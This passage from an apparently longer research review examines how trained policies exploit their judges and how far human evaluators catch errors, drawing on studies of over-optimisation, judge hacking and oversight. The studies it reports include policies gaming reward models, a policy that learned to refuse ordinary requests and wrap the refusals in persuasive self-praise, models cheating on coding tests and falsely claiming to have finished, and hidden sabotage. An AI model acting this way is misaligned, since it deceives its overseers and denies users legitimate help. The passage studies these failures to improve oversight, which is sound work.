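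The covariance can change sign during training. In the example above, suppose the true value of ordinary outputs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and approval tracks this variation perfectly. True value then rises at first, because most of the selection is among ordinary outputs. It peaks at about λ = 0.7, returns to its starting level by about λ = 1.2, and keeps falling after that, while approval rises throughout.

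Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimised outputs against one judge and scored the results with a second, better one. As optimisation continued, the second judge's scores rose and then fell, and they fell less when the first judge was a larger reward model. Much of the later work copied this use of a second judge.

### Drift penalties and extreme errors

Developers penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, partly in the hope of stopping before true value falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

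An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the original model's chance of producing an output that scores above t is 1/t³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy behaves like the original 99% of the time and produces one of these high-scoring outputs the other 1%. Its average score rises by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces an output scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses, its average score still rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. The penalty on this policy is tiny, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 responses are no better than before.

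The trick doesn't work when the tails are exponentially thin. If the chance of scoring above t were e^−t, gaining 10 this way would take close to 10 nats, however extreme the outputs were.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. Without independence, hard selection can end with no gain in true value, even if the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre outputs have any error. Hard selection then favours mediocre outputs with large positive errors over excellent ones, and average true value falls back to where it began.

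The failure proof shows that bad policies with high scores and low drift exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would both keep growing. They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, and scores on sampled text looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for high-scoring strings, they found modest scores on extremely improbable text. Using the best string 1% of the time would increase drift by about 13 nats and reward by about 0.02. Since Gao, Schulman and Hilton had nevertheless seen over-optimisation, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on true value. Heavy tails remain a risk for other kinds of reward, such as trading profits.

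The effect of best-of-n sampling also depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assume that true value is bounded and that errors are independent of it. As n grows, the selected output keeps improving if errors are normally distributed, levels off if their tails are exponential, and returns to the quality of a random draw for many heavier tails. If errors are instead largest for the worst outputs, the selected output can end up worse than a random draw even when errors are normally distributed.

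They also calculate when a flaw would show up. If approval goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of scores, the selected output comes from that range less than 2% of the time at n = 16 and 86% of the time at n = 2,000, so a test with a small n gives almost no information about this flaw.

Gui and colleagues then examined 13 real reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average response. In the worst case, the top-scoring program out of 32 was 17 percentage points less likely to be correct than one picked at random. Ordinary accuracy at ranking responses predicted these failures about as well as a measure restricted to the top scores, so developers who have only the ordinary measure can still use it to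 look for them. Neither measure can rule out a flaw that appears only beyond 32 responses.

### School mathematics with a model as judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against language-model judges. The task was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where correct answers are easy to count. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured the answer "yes". Wang used eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 policy–judge pairings, and ran each pairing two to four times without a drift penalty.

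Six of the pairings show the range of results. Both columns refer to the same 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Policy | Judge | Share the judge accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
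| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. Average accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting level in any of the 12 pairings. Unlike the over-optimisation curves, these runs had no early phase in which training clearly helped. The judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training led the models to produce more of them.

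The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a slip or a misreading. One solution correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A hurried person might well accept it too, but Wang didn't test human judges.

To test whether these policies could have improved under any judge, Wang repeated the training with correctness itself as the reward. The larger policy gained 0.054 in accuracy on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.096, so the model judges do seem to be the reason it failed to improve under them. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence about that judge. Its steep falls under weaker judges are stronger evidence, because it finished at 0.32 when rewarded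 for correctness, against 0.02 to 0.11 under the three worst judges. Mistakes in reading off final answers explain only a little of these falls. They accounted for 17 of 300 supposedly wrong answers in a check of pairings where the answer format had drifted.

Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 0.23 to 0.47, which could have misled a developer watching the runs. Wang checked four of the rising pairings and found that most of the increase came from the policy giving its most probable answer more often. When Wang had the policies give only their most probable answer at each step, accuracy did not detectably improve.

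Policies tended to exploit a judge less when its quality before training was higher. Wang measured quality by how often the judge scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, and exploitation by the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Across the 12 pairings, the correlation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang notes that this interval is somewhat too narrow because many pairings share a judge or a policy. Within each model family the larger judge did better, but families differed a lot. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, exploitation reached 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

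A rival explanation is that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly exploitation sets in. Two comparisons planned in advance gave evidence against this. In one, the pairing whose judge had the larger advantage passed the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they supervise, the case that matters most for future oversight.

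### Which flaw a policy exploits first

The exponential weighting treats the optimiser as if it could reach every output straight away. In reinforcement learning, a flaw has no effect until the policy happens to produce an output that triggers it and the judge rewards that output. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this observation into a forecast made before training:

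exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

If 2% of responses show the pattern and the judge accepts half of them, a training step with 256 responses yields about 2.6 rewarded examples.

They tested this with 14 patterns of reply that have no real mathematical content but that some judges still mark as correct. The policy almost never produced these on its own: only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of them. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in an earlier stage of training, at rates they chose independently of the judges' weaknesses. The policy began exploiting a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 was it the pattern the judge accepted most often, and in only 2 was it the one the policy produced most often.

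In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictions pointed to different ones. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited in all six runs. It also predicted when exploitation would begin, since doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it started. When they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, to imitate a patch, their forecasts identified the next pattern to be exploited in three runs out of four.

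The policy learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems. The training method samples eight responses to a problem and rewards each one relative to the rest of the group. By its formula, a response gets a relative reward of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted. On a hard problem, the empty reply is often the only one the judge accepts, so training strongly reinforces it. On an easy problem, the judge also accepts correct answers, so the empty reply gets a smaller reward.

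Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. Once that pattern fills most of the responses, another that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, as long as the policy still occasionally produces the replacement. This follows from the covariance rule, under which a pattern spreads when it gets more approval than the policy's current responses. An audit that measures exposure only once, before training, will therefore miss the patterns that take over later.

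A judge with higher overall accuracy can still be exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues compared a general-purpose model with a version of it fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (0.98 against 0.93), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. Wang used only judges that had not been fine-tuned, and limits the link between judge quality and exploitation to judges of that kind.

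This is the most direct evidence so far that a developer can anticipate where an optimiser will go. But the developer must have already listed the flaw, because nobody can calculate exposure for a pattern they haven't thought of, and must know how often the judge is wrong about it, which takes an independent check. It is also unclear how well the forecast works for flaws that nobody planted. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps, but a longer run gives a policy more chances to find a flaw by chance.

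### A gold judge with flaws of its own

Reference answers exist for school mathematics but not for creative writing or advice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton in using a stronger model's scores as a substitute for the truth. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores, trained three policies against the smaller judges, and then used the gold judge to score the policies' responses.

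Some of the small judges gave a mark immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's reasoning, wrote out their own reasoning first. Policies trained against the judges that marked immediately showed the familiar pattern of reaching nearly full marks from their training judge while their gold marks eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A drift penalty didn't prevent it either, and giving the judge marking guidelines written by the gold judge didn't help.

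Policies trained against the reasoning judges also received very high scores from the gold judge. On a chart, this looks like a solution to over-optimisation.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that persuaded the judge to give it a high mark. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn about this behaviour, but it still gave high marks. The method also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy beat the baseline there about 90% of the time in creative writing, a higher rate than several much stronger models achieved.

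In terms of the judging and modelling gaps, gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, stands in for the human. The reasoning judges reproduced its marks well enough in the places that mattered for the policy to find errors in the gold judge itself. The collapse under the simpler judges was visible in the gold marks, but the problem under the reasoning judges was not, and people found it only by reading the text.

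Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses poorly predicted the results of training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a small reasoning judge that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.9, and policies trained against it earned high scores from the gold judge. The same model without that training scored 85.1, and its policies collapsed in the usual way. Policies also collapsed when trained against a larger judge that gave its scores immediately, although that judge scored 87.8 on agreement. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on responses from before training, but the judges' important differences were on responses that only a trained policy produces.

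The gold marks rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggests that the policies found the trick only then. A developer who stopped at 500 steps would have seen a modest improvement and little cause for alarm.

### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

Every judge in these training experiments was a model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) tested whether ordinary training on feedback would make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

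In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

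Wen and colleagues trained the models with automated rewards instead of the evaluators' own verdicts. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on earlier human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected from chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

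| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the rise. Evaluators said the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence for its answers to the story questions. In programming, it wrote code that was less readable, and code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

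The paper attributes these results to a standard training pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. While trying to build on the work, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they inspected the code and found that training cut each story off after a few hundred words. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88% of examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer.

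The reward model saw none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. Because the policy usually couldn't know the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing. In programming, training cut off the task description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

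Chandna and colleagues then repaired the story task for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer policy model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Reward rose during training as before, but this time accuracy also rose, from about 49% to 72%.

The repair changed the stories, the model and the prompts at once. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't improve, while the newer model or the prompts may explain why the decline disappeared. They didn't repair the task-specific reward model or the programming task. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would approve more of the repaired model's remaining wrong answers.

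Wen and colleagues replied that flawed reward models were part of their design. They said they had neither told the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so, and they regard its effect on the evaluators as unintended. They added that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that hiding the story imitates people who lack the time to read a long source. They also described the work as a model organism, a deliberately built example of a problem for others to study.

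That reply supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. A reward model that can't see the story reasonably imitates a rater who doesn't read it, but the paper never mentions this arrangement, and readers wouldn't guess it from "standard RLHF pipeline". The measurements on people still stand, though. Evaluators who had the story approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. The re-examination removes the reason to expect an effect of that size from ordinary training, at least on the story questions. There is less reason to doubt the programming result, but no one has re-run that experiment with the truncation fixed.

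Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, which they say has already appeared in products trained on users' own ratings. The training set-up withheld the story, so nearly the whole task became a region where the judge lacked the evidence it needed. When that evidence was restored, honest answers became the easier way to earn reward. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in that exploitation did not appear on easy problems. Optimisation does not inherently favour deception, and correct answers may earn more reward where the policy can do the task and the judge can tell whether it has.

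### How much of this evidence concerns people

The training experiments differ in who gave the verdicts, and that limits what they can say about human approval.

| Study | Source of the training reward | Source of true value | Human judges tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Untuned language models | Reference answers | None |
| Lyu and colleagues | Language models that see the reference answer | Reference answers | None |
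| Liu and colleagues | Small models imitating a larger one | The larger model, then the researchers' own reading | None |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models trained on human verdicts, or two easy tests | Untimed readers, or full test suites | 45 |
| Chandna and colleagues | A reward model given the full story | Untimed readers | None |

The evidence that policies exploit model judges is strong and covers several model families, tasks and training recipes. The evidence that they exploit human judges rests on one study whose set-up is disputed, and even in that study the policy was trained with a reward model or a pair of tests, not directly on the evaluators' judgements.

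Human judges would probably not share some of these flaws. Few people would accept an empty reply as a solution, or give full marks to a refusal because it contains self-praise. They are more likely to miss a wrong total at the end of a neat solution, since spotting it requires redoing the sum. To find out which errors people share with model judges, researchers have to show people answers whose correctness the researchers already know.

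## Experiments that check human judges against known answers

Researchers can show people items of known quality, compare each verdict with the known answer, and sort the errors by kind of input. If 100 people see the coat question and 70 approve the wrong answer, £100, the false positive rate on that input is 70%, which researchers can measure without training a model.

### How the experiments work

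In a reference-answer experiment, people judge a model's unaltered responses, and researchers check the verdicts against an answer key. In a planted-error experiment, researchers insert the mistakes themselves, so they know where each one is and how large it is. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than those a model makes on its own.

Both designs may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the items rarely come from a model trained to win people's approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved many more of the model's wrong answers after such training than before it.

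Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a model answers 36 of 48 questions correctly and a judge approves all 48 answers. The judge is right 75% of the time but has caught none of the 12 errors. Researchers therefore need to report how often people approve bad responses separately from how often they reject good ones, but several of the studies below don't separate the two.

A judge can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. A rater might reject the answer of £100 for the coat because they think it leaves out sales tax. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked the specific error in each flawed solution, so researchers can compare the flaw a judge names with the real one. The human experiments below don't score people this way, so their accuracy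 figures include some correct rejections made for the wrong reason.

Both designs work only where somebody already knows the answer, and researchers also remove doubtful items. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested fact-checkers and dropped any sentence that even one of three reference raters thought needed no assessment. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted 34 errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and discarded eight because experts disagreed about the right score or would have needed knowledge from outside the video. Removing such items is sensible, since a faulty answer key makes good judges look bad, but it leaves the least clear cases untested.

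### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each one, and the majority label became the reference answer. Then 475 lay raters judged the sentences using ordinary web research and were right 75.1% of the time.

A majority vote of the five or six raters on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). If five raters had erred independently, their majority vote would have been about 90% accurate. Part of the shortfall comes from a rule that counted ties as "inaccurate", but the shortfall also suggests that raters tend to misjudge the same sentences.

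The researchers had also built an AI fact-checker, which searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. For those 280 they compared ten groups of about 72 raters, each of which saw a different part of the AI's work or none of it. Three of the groups show the pattern:

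| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Unaided raters leaned toward the truth even where the AI was wrong, so asking more of them would usually have helped. Because the 45% is below half, the assistant had turned this partly random error into systematic error, which a larger panel of raters who saw the wrong verdict and the argument for it would tend to confirm.

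Whether such help makes raters more accurate on average depends on how accurate the assistant is. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing raters the assistant's full output would beat showing them nothing once the assistant was right more than about 53% of the time, and would beat showing them only quotations above about 74%. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would therefore show raters the full output of any sufficiently accurate assistant. But training moves a policy toward inputs where the assistant and the rater are both wrong, and showing the full output makes those more common.

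Jain and colleagues offered other raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but a wrong verdict with reasoning still misled them. Practice didn't fix the problem either. In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences to 74.1%, but those who saw the AI's full output, including its stated confidence, reached only 70.0%.

The benefit of quotations without a verdict is less certain. Of the nine kinds of help, only this one significantly raised overall accuracy, but the test wasn't corrected for nine comparisons, and the benefit disappeared among the practised raters. The study doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, so raters may have accepted false sentences, rejected true ones, or both.

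### Judging work beyond one's expertise

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that lay raters would find much harder to look up than facts about lakes or strawberries: contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions, each with two options. For each question, participants gave a probability for each option, saw GPT-4's answer, gave new probabilities, spent about twenty minutes on online research and then gave final probabilities. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

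Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 75%, so participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers as they did after roughly sixteen hours of research each.

The direction of the error is clearer here than in the fact-checking study. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they saw it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing against the answer, and one reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The research lists contributed to this, since experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions on the wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson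 toward the truth.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But an unbiased researcher might also have become more confident. Suppose you are 75% sure that the AI is right, and that your research would turn up a contradiction 40% of the time if the AI were wrong and 5% if it were right. Finding no contradiction should make you about 83% sure. You would find none for 60% of the wrong answers, so you would become more confident in those answers even if you reasoned correctly.

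The experiment had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Such a group could have helped to separate these explanations. The verdict is an equally bad training signal under either explanation, but the remedy would differ. Hiding the AI's answer might correct a bias, but it would not give judges knowledge of surgery.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered general-knowledge questions better than either the people or the model alone. People took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Perhaps they gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions probably take more turns too, so the difference is only suggestive. If this explanation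 is right, people using the model scored well without detecting its errors on subjects they didn't know.

### Experts and planted errors

Recruiting better judges is the natural response. In the teaching-video study, Dong and colleagues recruited twelve people from Taiwanese universities, all with a degree and teaching experience. The participants watched twelve videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had shifted some of its scores by at least two points.

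An expert counted as catching an error if they rated their agreement with the false score at 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts caught the 26 usable errors 44% of the time, and they objected to about 10% of the scores that were roughly right. They caught undeserved praise 51% of the time and undeserved criticism 40% of the time, so they were not especially lenient, although nine errors of praise and seventeen of criticism are too few to establish a difference. The size of the error mattered more than its direction, as they caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

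Experts rarely made their own scores worse when they missed an error. In the cases with a planted error, experts changed their scores only 21% of the time, and 17% of those changes were in the wrong direction, so experts made their scores worse in less than 4% of those cases. Committing to a score before seeing the AI's may have protected them, but raters in most training pipelines see the AI's response first.

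The reference scores are a weak point because one researcher set them after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another. This probably doesn't affect the catch rate much, since the planted errors were large. Experts could tell planted errors from sound scores almost equally well under four other ways of setting the reference.

One biology video contained a real error that is more worrying than any of the planted ones. The narrator placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the error. If each expert had a 44% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve would miss it would be about one in a thousand.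 They evidently shared a gap in their knowledge, so asking twelve of them was no better than asking one on that point, whereas a biologist would probably have spotted the error at once.

### What people catch that models miss

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people and a model across a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 items with known answers from nine sources and gave them to 420 lay raters, mostly experienced in evaluating AI output, and to the model GPT-5-mini. The raters could search the web and even use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. These are some of the results, with the human figure based on a majority of three to five people:

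| Task (source) | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions that need web searches (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Answer questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Answer graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Notice an assistant with a hidden goal (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Notice an assistant defending false answers (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
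| Notice sabotage in an agent's work (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |

The three deception tasks are the most informative about approval because raters judged an AI system instead of answering questions themselves. They read a record of what the system did, then said whether its behaviour was suspicious.

People did worst at detecting sabotage. Individual raters were right 43.8% of the time. About two-thirds of the SHADE-Arena records contained sabotage, so a rater who called every record suspicious would have scored about 67%. Xu and colleagues don't report misses and false alarms separately. But if the test items had the same mix as the whole set, raters missed between about a third of the sabotage, if they called every innocent record suspicious, and about 84%, if they raised no false alarms.

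Some of the false alarms may come from errors in the answer key. The records labelled innocent came from agents that had finished their legitimate task but not the sabotage, and a few might contain a failed sabotage attempt that a careful rater would rightly find suspicious.

Whether people noticed sabotage depended on its type. They noticed actions that resemble everyday fraud, such as an agent sending inappropriate emails, but GPT-5-mini was better at noticing harm hidden in routine steps, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. Checking an amount means comparing every action with the instructions, which is tedious, and a quick look at the record gives no reason to do it. In Hidden Agenda, people similarly recognised an assistant steering a conversation toward getting a researcher's email address, but missed suspicious links presented as learning materials.

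The deceptive conversations in Hidden Agenda were all ones in which the original user had done what the assistant secretly wanted, such as clicking the link, so every one of those users had been taken in. Raters scored well on the same conversations, but they were asked whether the assistant was suspicious. The innocent conversations also had endings written by a different model, which may have given raters a clue. People clicking a thumbs-up button aren't asked about suspicious behaviour, so experiments like these may overstate how often they would catch deception.

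A human majority was right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of all items. The model was wrong on about 31% of items, so people could have corrected roughly three in ten of its errors. Xu and colleagues couldn't reliably identify which errors these were. Their best rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer reached 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

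### Using help to reveal errors in unaided approval

A developer can also collect verdicts on the same inputs with and without help for the judges, and look for inputs where the verdict changes. This needs no answer key, but the developer can treat a change as a correction only if they know that this kind of help makes judges more accurate on similar inputs.

The effect of AI help on fact-checking accuracy depends on the kind of help. Quotations without the AI's verdict raised judges' accuracy by eight points where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. A change in a judge's verdict after reading the quotations is therefore a reasonable sign that the unaided verdict was mistaken. Reasoning with the AI's verdict lowered accuracy from 61.5% to about 45% where the AI was wrong. Most changes in those cases would replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a developer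 who treated them as corrections would mark sound approval as unreliable.

Xu and colleagues tested a milder form of suggestion. On items where GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Where its main answer was right, raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% unaided to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. They call this over-reliance, and 61% of responses adopted an AI suggestion when the AI's main answer was wrong. But people did no worse on those items than they had unaided. Right suggestions would be expected to help more than wrong ones, so the difference between the two gains doesn't by itself show that people trusted the AI too much.

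Debate is a more ambitious way to expose errors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right, on the theory that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

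Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the true claim in some cases and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The single-adviser setup is closer to ordinary approval, where a rater sees no argument except the one in the response.

The gain is statistically significant but fragile. The number of correct judges rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also began ten points below the adviser group, before either had read any arguments. If some of those judges were guessing, their accuracy would have moved toward 50% even without a debate. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance with groups this small.

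Combining judges' votes seemed to help more than having the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges afterwards and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after a debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

Models as judges gave mixed results, despite the paper's title. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models began far above the human judges, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. In other runs, the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. This may only show that the model followed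 its instructions, so it is weak evidence about how a model that sincerely held the belief would respond to an argument.

Jain and colleagues also tested a simple debate, in which raters saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9%, no better than the 67.3% of unaided raters. The wrong output did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because the opposing one cancelled it out, or because raters skipped the text, which was twice as long as in any other condition.

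### Would reviewers catch the errors in AI research?

Nobody has yet run this kind of experiment on AI research itself. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if AI agents take over research on AI safety, their work will contain errors that human reviewers rarely catch, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

- Assessing a new AI system's safety is hard to supervise, since it involves judgements such as how far a result from a small test model applies to the real one.
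- Agents that train on those judgements learn to produce work that reviewers accept, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers don't see.
- Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, and reviewers won't think to look for them. An agent might give a test file a name that tells the model under test what the test is for.
- Later research usually exposes mistakes, but perhaps not before a wrongly approved system is in use.

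They add that correct papers can support a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. A reviewer could check each paper properly and still approve a badly overconfident summary.

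Bowkis and colleagues offer evidence of how often models make errors. They cite convincing but false proofs, reports that oversell unfinished work, and tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. This evidence doesn't measure how often reviewers miss such errors, and they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

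The second step also leaves out how many errors there are. Suppose an early agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better agent makes 30 errors that are harder to spot, and reviewers catch only 40% of them, so 18 get through. Slightly fewer errors survive even though the catch rate has halved. Bowkis and colleagues' argument requires the catch rate to fall faster than the error rate, and nobody has measured either for research of this kind. The sabotage hidden in routine steps and the meiosis mistake make the worry plausible, but neither involved reviewing research.

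They do propose a suitable experiment. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find the errors with AI help. This planted-error study would measure the catch rate, which the argument lacks.

### Conditions under which approval fails

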